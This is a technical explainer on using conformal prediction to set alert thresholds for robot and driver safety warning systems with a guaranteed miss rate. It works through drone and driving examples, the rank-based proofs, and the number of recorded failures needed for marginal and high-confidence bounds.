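# Conformal prediction for safety warnings with a guaranteed miss rate

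## What a guaranteed miss rate means

A warning system monitors a machine, such as a robot arm, a car or a drone, and raises an alert when the machine fails or is about to fail. Any such system will sometimes miss a failure. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that limits how often this happens. The user picks a maximum miss rate, say 5%, and the method uses a few dozen recorded failures to set the alert threshold so that the chance of missing the next failure is at most 5%. This guarantee holds however good or bad the detector is and whatever the failures look like, as long as future failures arise in the same way as the recorded ones.

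### A drone, a gate and 45 stopped flights

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) presents a warning system for a quadcopter, a small four-rotor drone, that uses a camera to steer itself through a gate. A neural network converts each image and some recent readings into thrust and rotation commands, but the drone doesn't always make it through. The researchers simulated 200 flights from varied starting points. One of them watched the replays and stopped the 45 flights that seemed to have veered too far to make the gate.

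Each of the 45 is a *failure*, an event that the warning system should flag, even if nothing crashed. Here the annotator's judgement defines failure, so a more nervous annotator, who stopped flights sooner, would have produced a more cautious warning system. A rule can also define failure. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a driver-alert system in which a situation counts as unsafe when another car comes closer than a set distance.

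The *error state* is the state of the machine when a run first counts as failed. A state may be a list of numbers, such as position, tilt and velocity, or, for this drone, the camera image. Of the 200 flights, 45 failed, and each failed flight provides one error state. These 45 states are the only direct evidence of what failure looks like.

During a new flight, the system computes a *score* for each state, and a low score means the state resembles past failures. Feldman and colleagues' simplest score is the distance to the nearest recorded error state. Luo and colleagues run a prediction model forward and use the predicted distance to the nearest car. The system gives an *alert* when the score is at or below a *threshold*, r. Conformal prediction sets r for whatever score it is given. All the states that would trigger an alert make up the *failure region*, written C(ε), which Feldman and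 colleagues call the suspected unsafe sublevel (SUS) region.

### Two rates, and why one of them is cheap

Two conditional probabilities describe how well the system works. The vertical bar reads "given".

- Miss rate = Pr(no alert | failure), also called the false negative rate.
- False alarm rate = Pr(alert | no failure), also called the false positive rate.

The first looks only at runs that fail, the second only at runs that do not. The conformal guarantee concerns the first. For a figure ε that the user chooses,

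Pr(no alert | failure) ≤ ε.

The proof of the miss-rate bound is a short counting argument about ranks. An alert counts as a hit even if it comes only when the system reaches the error state, so the bound does not guarantee any advance notice.

A low miss rate is easy to achieve if nothing else matters. A system that alerts all the time misses nothing, but nobody would use it because its false alarm rate is 100%, as Luo and colleagues point out. Another system could ignore the drone and, once per flight, sound an alarm with probability 90%. Its miss rate would be exactly 10%, which satisfies the bound for ε = 10%, but its alarms would carry no information about the flight.

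A guaranteed miss rate is not evidence that a detector can detect failures. Luo and colleagues aim for a provable bound at a small ε, such as 2%, with as few false alarms as possible. The theorem guarantees the bound, but the false alarm rate has to be measured, because it depends on how well the score separates failures from ordinary operation.

### Three probabilities that are easy to confuse

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 runs and 50 of them fail. The warning system gives no alert in 5 of the 50 failed runs. It gives an alert in 95 of the 950 successful runs, a false alarm rate of 10%. Nobody acts on the alerts, so they don't change how any run ends.

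| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| No failure | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Three different figures describe the same five missed failures:

- Pr(no alert | failure) = 5/50 = 10%. Of the runs that fail, one in ten fails without an alert.
- Pr(failure and no alert) = 5/1,000 = 0.5%. Of all runs, one in 200 fails without an alert.
- Pr(failure | no alert) = 5/860 ≈ 0.58%. Of the runs without an alert, about one in 172 fails.

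The guarantee bounds the 10% figure. (It bounds a probability, so a batch with 7 misses among 50 failures would not contradict it: if the true miss rate is 10% and misses are independent, luck alone produces 7 or more nearly a quarter of the time.)

Pr(failure and no alert) is the miss rate multiplied by how often the machine fails. Writing β for the probability that a run fails, Feldman and colleagues derive the bound

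Pr(failure and no alert) ≤ εβ,

which gives 10% × 5% = 0.5% in the example. They suggest using it backwards to choose ε. Say an operator of the gate-flying drone will accept an unwarned failure in 1% of flights. The annotator stopped 45 of 200, so β is about 22.5%, and ε should be at most 1%/22.5%, or about 4.4%. Since 22.5% is itself an estimate from 200 flights, they mention putting a more conservative figure for β in its place.

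By the same formula, unwarned failures can be rare because the machine rarely fails, even if the warning system is poor. A machine that fails once in 10,000 runs has an unwarned failure in at most 0.01% of them even with the warning system turned off. Readers therefore need to know β to judge a claim that a system leaves "only 0.01% of runs" to fail without warning.

Pr(failure | no alert) is probably what an operator in front of a quiet monitor most wants to know, and a bound on the miss rate does not settle it. With m for the miss rate and f for the false alarm rate,

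Pr(failure | no alert) = mβ / (mβ + (1 − f)(1 − β)).

The chance that a run without an alert will fail also depends on the false alarm rate, because false alarms leave fewer good runs without an alert. The device that sounds an alarm at random in 90% of runs misses 5 of the 50 failures on average, but it also raises 855 false alarms. That leaves 95 good runs and 5 failures without an alert, so a run without an alert has a 5% chance of failing, the same as any other run. If a detector missed 5 failures and raised an alarm in all 950 good runs, every run without an alert would fail, even though the miss rate would still be 10%.

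### What the guarantee assumes

Statisticians call the conformal guarantee distribution-free and finite-sample, but it requires exchangeable data.

*Distribution-free* means that the bound holds whatever probability distribution the data come from. The more familiar way to get an error bound is to assume a shape for the data, such as a bell curve, and then test whether the assumption fits. In her tutorial *Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty Without Distributional Assumptions Via Conformal Prediction*, Barber asks what happens if the test can only detect violations under some further assumption. With only 45 camera images of failures, there would be little hope of checking any assumed shape. The conformal bound requires no such assumption, and it holds regardless of the detector's quality.

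A *finite-sample* bound holds for whatever number of examples the user has. Many statistical guarantees are instead asymptotic, meaning they become accurate only as the data grow without limit. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) lists finite-sample validity among the features that distinguish the conformal approach. This matters a good deal for warnings because failures are scarce and often expensive to collect; most of Luo and colleagues' experiments had only about 50 unsafe examples. With too few failures, however, the system can meet the bound only by alerting on nearly everything.

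A sequence is *exchangeable* if every ordering of it is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but independence isn't required. For example, to test their system on the drone data, Feldman and colleagues repeatedly picked 30 of the 45 failures at random to set the threshold and kept the other 15 for checking. Because the split was random, all orderings of the 30 flights and any one of the 15 are equally likely. Given the pool of 45, these 31 flights are exchangeable but not independent, since a flight that fills one place cannot fill another.

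The random split in that example makes the assumption true by construction, so a measured miss rate below ε confirms the mathematics and the code. It doesn't show whether next month's flights will fail in the same way as these 45.

Successive camera images from a single flight are not exchangeable. Each image closely resembles the one before, so shuffling them would make the drone appear to jump around the room. More generally, as Barber's counterexample shows, a time series whose values depend on one another is not exchangeable even if its overall statistics never change. Feldman and colleagues take one error state from each failed flight, because states within a flight depend heavily on each other while separate flights do not.

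A miss-rate bound requires the next error state to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, but the safe runs can follow any pattern. The bound is "distribution-free" in that failures may follow any distribution, as long as past and future failures share it. If an engineer retrains the drone's controller after the 45 failures are recorded, new failures may come from a different distribution, and the original bound may no longer hold.

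### From sets of labels to sets of states

Conformal prediction began as a way to measure a classifier's confidence in each answer, rather than as a method for alarms. The method in *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 1998) takes a new example, tries each of two possible labels on it, and checks how unusual the completed data set looks. If one label makes the data look very odd, the other label gets high confidence. In telling handwritten 2s from 7s, the method made 5 mistakes in 100, while an ordinary support vector machine, the classifier it was based on, made 1 but gave no confidence figure. In 2002, Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced a variant that needs less computation because it fits the model on one part of the data and calibrates it on another. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out the mathematical framework in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005),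 which Angelopoulos and colleagues describe as the first book on the subject.

Conformal prediction usually returns a set of plausible labels. Given a blurred photograph, for example, it might return "cat or dog". The set is guaranteed to contain the true label with probability at least 1 − ε. A weak model produces large sets, and a set that contains every label is always correct but useless, like an alarm that never stops.

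The ordinary guarantee is almost useless for a warning system that chooses between the labels "failure" and "no failure". In the 1,000 runs above, a system that always answers "no failure" is right 95% of the time, so it meets a 95% guarantee while missing all 50 failures. Luo and colleagues therefore use Mondrian conformal prediction, which gives a separate guarantee for each class, and apply it only to the unsafe class. Their system alerts unless the new case is different enough from the recorded unsafe cases for the system to reject the label "unsafe".

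Feldman and colleagues dispense with labels. Their data points are the error states themselves, and the set that they construct, the failure region C(ε), consists of states where the next failure might plausibly occur. The guarantee becomes

Pr(the next error state lies in C(ε)) ≥ 1 − ε.

This probability is the *coverage*, and one minus the coverage is the chance that the next error state falls outside the region. The researchers can fix the whole region before the drone takes off, so in flight the system only has to check whether the current state lies inside it.

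Calibrating on failures reverses a common practice. Feldman and colleagues note that designers of anomaly detectors, which flag anything unlike normal operation, have typically used conformal prediction to control the false alarm rate. They set the threshold from normal runs, which limits false alarms but allows any miss rate. Setting the threshold from failures limits the miss rate instead, with no guarantee on false alarms. If the score separates failures from safe states poorly, C(ε) has to grow until it contains enough of the failures, and it takes in states from safe flights as it grows.

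## Setting the alarm threshold from past failures

An engineer can set the threshold using only the scores of the recorded failures, sorted from lowest to highest. The rule below assumes that the engineer chose the score in advance, without using those failures. Luo and colleagues' predicted distance to the nearest car meets this condition if the prediction model was trained on other data. The distance to the nearest recorded error state is computed from the recorded failures themselves, so it violates the assumption and requires a different argument.

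### The rule

1. Compute the score of each of the N recorded failures.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Compute k = ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. Set the threshold r to the k-th lowest score, and alert whenever a new score is at or below r.

Angelopoulos and colleagues give the same formula for split conformal prediction in general.

Suppose a driver-alert system has 25 recorded failures, each a moment when another car came within 3 metres. Each failure's score is the distance the prediction model had forecast shortly before. If the user wants a miss rate of at most 10%, then k = ⌈26 × 0.9⌉ = ⌈23.4⌉ = 24, so the threshold is the 24th lowest score. In an invented set of 25 scores, most are under 5 metres and the three highest are 7.9, 9.4 and 15.2. The 24th lowest is 9.4, so the system alerts whenever the forecast distance is 9.4 metres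 or less.

The alarm distance is about three times the 3 metres that define a failure, because the forecasts are sometimes badly wrong. In the case with a score of 15.2, the model forecast that the other car would stay well clear, but it didn't. A worse model would produce more such cases and a higher r, and so more alerts in harmless traffic.

### Why the bound holds

If we sort the score of a new failure together with the 25 recorded ones, and no two scores are equal, the new score takes one of 26 places. Exchangeability makes every ordering of the 26 equally likely, so the new score has a 1 in 26 chance of landing in each place.

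The new score is below the 24th lowest recorded score exactly when it lands in one of the first 24 places. The system therefore alerts on a new failure with probability 24/26, or 92.3%, and misses it with probability 2/26, or 7.7%. For any N and ε, as long as k is no larger than N,

Pr(alert | failure) = k/(N+1) ≥ 1 − ε,

where the inequality holds because k is (N+1)(1−ε) rounded *up*.

Rounding up adds less than one place, so the coverage also stays below 1 − ε + 1/(N+1). Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) state both this upper limit and the lower one in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*. With 25 failures, the coverage exceeds the target by less than 1/26, or about 3.8 percentage points, however bad the detector is.

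The argument uses only the order of the scores, so every alert stays the same if an engineer converts the distances from metres to feet or squares them all. The bound is distribution-free because the shape of the distribution affects how far apart the scores lie, but not how likely a new score is to take each place in the order.

The calculation uses N+1 rather than N because the new failure takes up a place of its own among the recorded ones. With N, the threshold would go where 90% of the 25 recorded failures lie at or below it, which is the 23rd score, since 25 × 0.9 = 22.5. The system would then catch a new failure only in the first 23 of 26 places, for a miss rate of 11.5%, above the promised limit of 10%.

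*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) accounts for the extra place by adding a score of infinity to the N recorded ones, as a stand-in for the new score. The threshold is the k-th lowest of these N+1 values. Raising a score that is already above the k-th lowest doesn't change the k-th lowest, so comparing the new score with a threshold computed beforehand gives the same answer as ranking it together with the N recorded scores.

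### Tied scores

Scores can coincide, for example if the software rounds distances to the nearest metre. The bound still holds, but the equality becomes an inequality. To see why, break ties by drawing lots, so that each score again has a place of its own and the new one is equally likely to take any of them. Whenever the draw puts the new score in the first k places, its value is at or below r and the system alerts. It also alerts if the new score equals r but drew a later place. Ties can therefore only add alerts, and

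Pr(alert | failure) ≥ k/(N+1).

The extra alerts can be numerous. *Optimal Transport-based Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that if no value occurs more than t times among the N+1 scores, the coverage is at most (k − 1 + t)/(N+1). With t = 1, this bound equals the exact figure given earlier, k/(N+1), but with a large t it allows coverage far above the target.

The extreme case is a detector that gives only a verdict, with a score of 0 for "failing" and 1 for "fine". Suppose it scored 24 of the 25 recorded failures as 0. The 24th lowest score is then 0, and the system alerts whenever the detector's verdict is "failing". If it scored only 23 of them as 0, the 24th lowest score is 1, and the system alerts all the time. A graded score, such as an estimated probability, avoids this jump.

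### The lowest miss rate that N failures can support

The 25 failures can't support every ε. Without ties, the rule gives:

| Requested ε | k | Threshold | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21 | 21st lowest score | 5/26 = 19.2% |
| 10% | 24 | 24th lowest score | 2/26 = 7.7% |
| 5% | 25 | highest score | 1/26 = 3.8% |
| 4% | 25 | highest score | 1/26 = 3.8% |
| 3% | 26 | none: always alert | 0% |

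At ε = 3% the rule requires the 26th lowest score, but there are only 25. The 26th is taken to be infinity, so every state triggers an alert. Using the highest recorded score as the threshold would not meet the 3% limit, because a new failure has a 1 in 26 chance, or 3.8%, of scoring higher than all 25. In general, the rule gives a usable threshold only if ε ≥ 1/(N+1), where N is the number of recorded failures. Feldman and colleagues' theorem has the same condition. The smallest usable ε is 3.8% for 25 failures and 1/46, or 2.2%, for the 45 stopped drone flights.

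Adding a margin to the threshold, say 5 metres above the highest recorded score, does not bring the guaranteed miss rate below 1/(N+1). The guarantee has to hold for every distribution of failure scores, including ones where the highest scores lie hundreds of metres apart and 5 metres makes almost no difference. The same is true of any other finite margin, because the scores can be spread even further apart. Getting below 1/(N+1) without alerting on everything requires either more recorded failures or an assumption about how far the scores can spread.

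When ε is near its floor, the alarm threshold depends on one or two unusual cases. In the invented data, lowering ε from 10% to 5% raises the threshold from 9.4 to 15.2 metres, which is the score of the worst forecast. If an annotator mislabelled that case as a failure, that error would determine the alarm distance.

### Why safe runs play no part

The rule ignores safe runs, however many there are. This is class-conditional calibration, or Mondrian conformal prediction, for the class "failure" alone. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that the coverage of each class then requires exchangeability only within that class, so the mix of failures and safe runs can change without invalidating the coverage guarantee.

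A pooled threshold, calibrated on all the classes together, does not have this protection. Podkopaev and Ramdas study *label shift*, in which the proportions of the classes change but the cases within each class look the same as before. They simulated three overlapping classes that made up 10%, 60% and 30% of the calibration data and 30%, 20% and 50% of the test data. Prediction sets with a pooled threshold fell short of the promised coverage. Such a threshold can meet its target by covering a common class well and a rare one badly, and it then falls short when the rare class becomes common.

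*Powerful batch conformal prediction for classification* (2024) reports a similar test on CIFAR, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. The calibration set had 2,000 images, of which 10% showed birds, 30% cats and 60% dogs. Each test batch had two birds, three cats and no dogs. Over 1,000 repetitions, the pooled methods could miss the target coverage by a wide margin, while the methods that calibrated each class separately achieved it.

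Suppose that winter raises the share of drives with a failure from 5% to 20%, but the failures look the same as before. The miss rate is still at most 10%, but the bound εβ on the share of all drives with an unwarned failure rises from 0.5% to 2%. Drivers could therefore see four times as many unwarned failures while the guarantee still holds.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also correct a pooled threshold by weighting each calibration case by the ratio of its class's new frequency to the old one. In practice someone has to estimate these ratios, and the guarantee then holds only in the limit of infinite data. Class-conditional calibration doesn't need the ratios and is valid for any N, but each class has to supply its own calibration data, and the prediction sets get larger where classes overlap. In a warning system, only the scarcest data, the past failures, then count towards the threshold.

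Ignoring safe runs also makes data collection easier. Luo and colleagues point out that a team can over-represent unsafe situations in its data without affecting the bound. They simulated this by deleting safe examples from a driving data set, and the results did not change qualitatively, because the deleted examples never enter the calculation. However, the team has to avoid changing which kinds of failures it collects. If it looks for near-misses only on motorways, its threshold may not suit near-misses on other roads.

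### The conformal p-value

A second calculation leads to the same alerts but gives each state a number as well as a yes or no. For a new state with score s, the conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of recorded failures with scores at or above s) / (N+1),

and the system alerts when p > ε. A high p-value means that many past failures had scores at least as high as this one, so the state is typical of failures.

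In the invented data, two recorded scores, 9.4 and 15.2, are above a new forecast distance of 8 metres. The forecast's p-value is 3/26, or 11.5%, which is above ε = 10%, so the system alerts. Only one score is above a forecast of 12 metres, so its p-value is 2/26, or 7.7%, and the system does not alert. The threshold of 9.4 gives the same results.

Alerting when a new score is at or below the k-th lowest recorded score is equivalent to alerting when p > ε, even when scores tie. A new score is at or below the k-th lowest exactly when at least N+1−k recorded scores are at or above it. Since k is (N+1)(1−ε) rounded up, N+1−k is (N+1)ε rounded down. The numerator of p is one more than the number of recorded scores at or above the new score, so the system alerts exactly when this numerator is at least one more than (N+1)ε rounded down. Because the numerator is a whole number, this is the same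 as it being greater than (N+1)ε, and dividing by N+1 gives p > ε.

The same floor applies here, because even a state that scores above every recorded failure has a p-value of 1/(N+1). If ε is smaller than this, p always exceeds ε and the system always alerts.

Feldman and colleagues define the p-value as the smallest ε at which the state lies outside the failure region C(ε), which comes to the same number. When p equals ε exactly, the state is outside the region and there is no alert. (A later sentence in their paper puts this borderline case inside the region, which conflicts with the definition.)

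In hypothesis testing terms, the null hypothesis is that the new state belongs with the recorded failures, and the system stays silent only if there is enough evidence against it. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that Pr(p ≤ ε) ≤ ε when the null hypothesis is true, which is again the miss-rate bound for a warning system. The reasoning resembles that of *rank tests*, classical tests that use only the order of the data. Kuchibhotla (2020), in *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests*, explains how both derive finite-sample guarantees from exchangeability, with no assumption about the distribution.

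The p-value measures how typical a state's score is of past failures, not the probability that the machine will fail. A state with p = 60% has a score that is ordinary for a failure, but the score may be just as ordinary for a safe run, because the formula uses no data from safe runs. An operator can follow the p-value throughout a run, as Feldman and colleagues suggest. The operator can also choose a different ε without recalibrating.

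### Luo and colleagues' version

Luo and colleagues presented their warning scheme at a robotics workshop in 2022 and published an extended version in 2023. Their notation separates what will happen from what a simulator forecasts:

- X is what the system observes now, such as the positions of nearby cars.
- Y is the simulator's forecast of the future if no one gives a warning.
- Z is the true future if no one gives a warning.
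- f(Z) is the true safety score, such as the actual distance to the nearest car. A situation is unsafe if f(Z) is below a cut-off f₀.
- g(Y) is the *surrogate safety score*, which the system computes from the forecast because it can't yet know Z.

Because real forecasts are imperfect, the system can't simply alert whenever g(Y) falls below f₀. It needs a second cut-off, on g, which it learns from past cases where both the forecast and the outcome are known. The bound holds for any choice of g.

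Their Algorithm 1 takes the set A of surrogate scores from the recorded unsafe cases, so its size |A| is the N of the rule above. For a new forecast, it computes

q = (number of scores in A below the new score + U + 1) / (|A| + 1),

and alerts if q ≤ 1 − ε. The term U handles ties. If the new score equals some of the recorded ones, U is a random whole number between 0 and the number of those ties, and otherwise it is 0. This is the drawing of lots from the proof above, carried out in the actual system. It avoids the extra alerts that ties cause, but two identical forecasts can then get different answers.

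Without ties, q is simply the new score's place divided by N+1. Their Proposition 1 states that the miss rate is at most

ε + 1/(1 + |A|),

which looks weaker than the bound of ε proved above. The difference is only in the rounding. Algorithm 1 alerts if the place is at most (N+1)(1−ε), and since places are whole numbers, this amounts to rounding *down*. Rounding down can lose almost one place, which is worth up to 1/(N+1) in the miss rate. Luo and colleagues call this term the discretization error.

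To guarantee a target of ε\*, they run the algorithm with the smaller value ε = ε\* − 1/(1 + |A|). This adds exactly one place before the rounding. The two rules then agree unless (N+1)(1−ε\*) is already a whole number, in which case Algorithm 1 is more cautious than it needs to be by one place. With a target of 10%:

| Procedure | 25 failures | 19 failures |
|---|---|---|
| k-th lowest score | alerts in 24 of 26 places, misses 7.7% | alerts in 18 of 20, misses 10% |
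| Algorithm 1 with ε = 10% | alerts in 23 of 26, misses 11.5% | alerts in 18 of 20, misses 10% |
| Algorithm 1 with the reduced ε | alerts in 24 of 26, misses 7.7% | alerts in 19 of 20, misses 5% |

The minimum number of past failures that the two methods need also differs by one. With 19 failures and a target of 5%, the k-th-lowest rule sets the threshold at the highest recorded score. With the same 19 failures, the reduced ε for Algorithm 1 is zero, so it alerts every time. It would need a 20th failure to avoid this.

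### Driver alerts on recorded traffic

Luo and colleagues tested Algorithm 1 on two public driving datasets, nuScenes and Lyft. Their simulator was Trajectron++, an existing model that forecasts the movements of other road users. Their safety score was a weighted distance that counts a car along the vehicle's direction of travel as closer than a car equally far to the side. They applied the same formula to the forecast and the true outcome, so here g and f are the same function.

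The nuScenes dataset has 952 scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. The Lyft dataset has about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds. Vehicles in the same scene influence one another, so the researchers picked one trajectory at random from each scene to get exchangeable cases. Trajectron++ was trained on the training portion of each dataset, so they calibrated the alarm on the validation portion. They pooled the available cases, randomly split them into calibration and test sets 100 times, and averaged the results.

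| | nuScenes | Lyft |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe cases for calibration | 50 to 70 | about 50 |
| Average miss rate | within 1 or 2 percentage points of ε | within 1 or 2 percentage points of ε |
| False alarm rate | well below 1% | shown only in a plot; "qualitatively similar" |

The miss rate stayed within the bound of Proposition 1 throughout, including on nuScenes when the researchers varied the cut-off f₀, but it could still slightly exceed ε. With 50 unsafe cases and ε = 5%, Algorithm 1 alerts in 48 of 51 places, which gives an expected miss rate of 5.9%. The k-th-lowest rule would alert in 49 places, for an expected miss rate of 3.9%.

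As with any random split, the miss rates are mainly a check on the mathematics and the code. The false alarm rate is more informative, because a rate below 1% means that the forecast distances separated unsafe cases from safe ones very well. But "unsafe" was a broad category here, since 50 to 70 unsafe cases would be around half or more of the 105 scenes in the nuScenes validation portion. These were probably ordinary close encounters rather than near-collisions, and a system meant to flag only imminent crashes might separate the two kinds of case less well.

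Luo and colleagues describe the variance in the miss rate across the 100 splits of the Lyft data as very low, at between 0.00096 and 0.0024 for ε from 2% to 10%. Variance is in squared units, though, which makes the spread look smaller than it is. At ε = 4% the variance was 0.0019, which is a standard deviation of about 4.4 percentage points. That is larger than ε, so a miss rate of 8% on a single split would not have been unusual. Some of the spread comes from the test sets, which were about as large as the calibration sets. With around 50 unsafe cases, each miss changes the measured rate by 2 points.

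## What the guarantee averages over, and how many failures it needs

The bound on the miss rate is a *marginal guarantee*, meaning it holds on average over both the recorded failures and the next one. But an engineer records one set of failures, sets one threshold and installs one system, whose fixed miss rate may be higher than ε. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that even with a marginal guarantee, an unusual batch of calibration data could lead to errors on nearly all future cases. For a warning system, an exact formula gives the chance of a bad batch, which depends only on N and k.

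### The miss rate of one system

The formula assumes that failures are independent and that no two scores are equal. We can replace each recorded score with the fraction of all possible failures that score at or below it, so a score with 70% of failures at or below it becomes 0.7. The new numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever distribution the scores had, and they stay in the same order. The system alerts on every failure that scores at or below the threshold, so the number that replaces the threshold is the system's coverage. The coverage therefore behaves like the k-th lowest of N random numbers between 0 and 1.

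For the k-th lowest number to land at c, k−1 of the others must land below c and N−k above it. The probability density of the coverage is therefore proportional to

cᵏ⁻¹ (1 − c)ᴺ⁻ᵏ,

which is the Beta(k, N+1−k) distribution. Its mean is k/(N+1), the same figure that the ranking argument gave. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the marginal guarantee controls only this mean, while the lower tail of the distribution gives the chance of a bad calibration.

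Luo and colleagues introduce their method by asking whether 30 dangerous situations are enough for a provable miss rate of 5%. For N = 30 and ε = 5%, k = ⌈31 × 0.95⌉ = 30, so the threshold is the highest recorded score. The average miss rate is 1/31, or 3.2%, which is below the 5% limit.

The miss rate of the system actually built exceeds 5% if the threshold falls below the top 5% of failure scores. Since the threshold is the highest of the 30, this happens when all 30 recorded failures come from the lower 95%, which has probability

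0.95³⁰ = 21%.

About one in five engineers who follow the rule correctly will therefore install a system that misses more than 5% of failures, and about one in 24 will install one that misses more than 10%.

### Fifty-nine failures for 95% confidence

A bound on the miss rate of the system actually built requires a second figure, δ, for the chance that the calibration data turn out too unrepresentative. A *high-confidence guarantee* says that, with probability at least 1−δ over the calibration data, the miss rate is at most ε. If the threshold is the highest recorded score, the miss rate exceeds ε with probability (1−ε)ᴺ, so the guarantee requires

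(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ.

A miss rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence requires at least 59 failures, because 0.95ⁿ first falls below 5% at n = 59, going from 5.1% at 58 failures to 4.8%.

This calculation is much older than conformal prediction. In 1941 the statistician Samuel Wilks worked out how large a sample must be for its extreme values to serve as *tolerance limits*, which contain a stated share of a population with a stated confidence. Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) shows that split conformal prediction in effect applies Wilks's limits to the scores. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) draws the same connection.

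With more than 59 failures, the engineer may be able to lower the threshold and leave a few recorded failures above it. The miss rate exceeds ε exactly when at most N−k of the N recorded failures fall in the top fraction ε of scores, so

Pr(miss rate > ε) = Pr(at most N−k successes in N trials, each with probability ε).

This is an ordinary binomial probability, and Vovk proves that tied scores can only make it smaller. The high-confidence threshold is the lowest recorded score for which this probability is at most δ. For ε = 5% and δ = 5%, the two kinds of guarantee give:

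| Recorded failures | Marginal threshold | Chance that its miss rate exceeds 5% | High-confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | highest score | 21% | none: always alert |
| 59 | 3rd highest | 43% | highest score |
| 100 | 5th highest | 44% | 2nd highest |
| 1,000 | 50th highest | 48% | 39th highest |

The third column rises with more data because the marginal rule lowers the threshold as failures are added, which raises the average miss rate from 3.2% to almost exactly 5%. Nearly half of all systems are then above the average, but not by much, because the standard deviation of the miss rate with 1,000 failures is only about 0.7 percentage points.

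The high-confidence threshold is always at least as high as the marginal one, so it causes at least as many false alarms. An engineer with only 30 failures can still make a high-confidence statement. If the threshold is the highest of the 30 scores, the average miss rate is 3.2%, and the system's actual miss rate is at most 9.5% with 95% confidence, because 0.905³⁰ is about 5%. The engineer can report both figures for the same threshold.

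Several recent papers develop guarantees of this kind. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, work on fast approximate models for engineering, where a designer may want error bounds for one region of an aircraft but have little data from it. They argue that when the calibration set is small, a single predictor's coverage can be far from the average. They propose a guarantee for the coverage of the one predictor actually built and provide software for it. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, uses the Beta distribution to find the least conservative setting that satisfies both a requested error rate and δ, much as in the last column of the table.

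These results require independent calibration data, a stronger condition than exchangeability. They also apply only to split conformal prediction, in which the score is fixed before calibration. Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, notes that full conformal methods, which use the same data to define the score and to calibrate it, cannot give such guarantees in general. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) proves such guarantees for some other methods if they are algorithmically stable, which roughly means that changing a few data points barely changes the fitted model. The 59-failure rule therefore doesn't automatically apply to the distance to the nearest recorded error state, which Feldman and colleagues calibrate with the full conformal method.

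### The claim that high confidence needs 1/ε² failures

Luo and colleagues give a much higher estimate of how many unsafe examples a high-confidence guarantee needs. They compare their method with *PAC learning* (short for "probably approximately correct"), the branch of learning theory that works with ε and δ. They say the marginal guarantee needs on the order of 1/ε unsafe examples, while the standard PAC analysis needs on the order of 1/ε².

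Their argument starts from a detector with a fixed threshold and counts its misses among M unsafe examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value, implies that with probability 1−δ

true miss rate ≤ observed miss rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2M).

To certify a miss rate of ε, the square-root term must be at most ε, even if the detector missed nothing. This requires M ≥ ln(1/δ)/(2ε²), or 600 examples when ε and δ are both 5%.

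The exact calculation requires only 59. If a detector has a miss rate above 5%, the chance that it catches all of 59 independent failures is below 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. Luo and colleagues describe the Hoeffding bound as the tightest possible up to constants. That is true for miss rates near 50%, where the observed rate varies most from sample to sample, but small miss rates vary much less. Solving (1−ε)ᴺ ≤ δ for N gives approximately

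N ≈ ln(1/δ)/ε,

which grows as 1/ε, just like the requirement for the marginal guarantee.

| ε | Marginal guarantee | High-confidence, exact (δ = 5%) | High-confidence, Hoeffding (δ = 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 failures | 29 | 150 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 600 |
| 2% | 49 | 149 | 3,745 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 14,979 |

So 95% confidence requires about three times as many failures as the marginal guarantee, and 99% confidence about 4.6 times as many. These ratios compare the smallest numbers of failures that give a usable threshold. More failures would allow a lower threshold with fewer false alarms.

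Vovk had already remarked that a sharper inequality than Hoeffding's is available when ε is small. Duchi proves one for the ordinary threshold, at the (1−ε) quantile of the recorded scores. With probability at least 1−δ, the miss rate exceeds ε by no more than

8 ln(1/δ)/(3N) + √(2ε(1−ε) ln(1/δ)/N).

Because ε now appears under the square root, both terms shrink to the size of ε once N is a moderate multiple of ln(1/δ)/ε.

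Luo and colleagues are right that 30 unsafe examples are too few to give high confidence that the miss rate is at most 5%, since a detector with a miss rate of exactly 5% has a 21% chance of catching all 30. But their nuScenes experiments had 50 to 70 unsafe cases for calibration, about as many as the high-confidence guarantee needs.

### One driver and a fleet

Luo and colleagues also defend the marginal guarantee from the driver's point of view. Most drivers face at most one collision, so they have little reason to care whether the system's misses come in clusters. They care about the chance of a miss on that one occasion, which the marginal guarantee bounds.

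They add that the marginal guarantee always holds, while a PAC guarantee holds only with probability 1−δ. This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because the marginal figure already averages over the bad calibrations. With 30 failures, the average miss rate of 3.2% includes the 21% of systems with a miss rate above 5%. A driver who can't tell a lucky calibration from an unlucky one can reasonably go by the average, but every car with the same software has the same threshold, so an unlucky calibration affects all of them.

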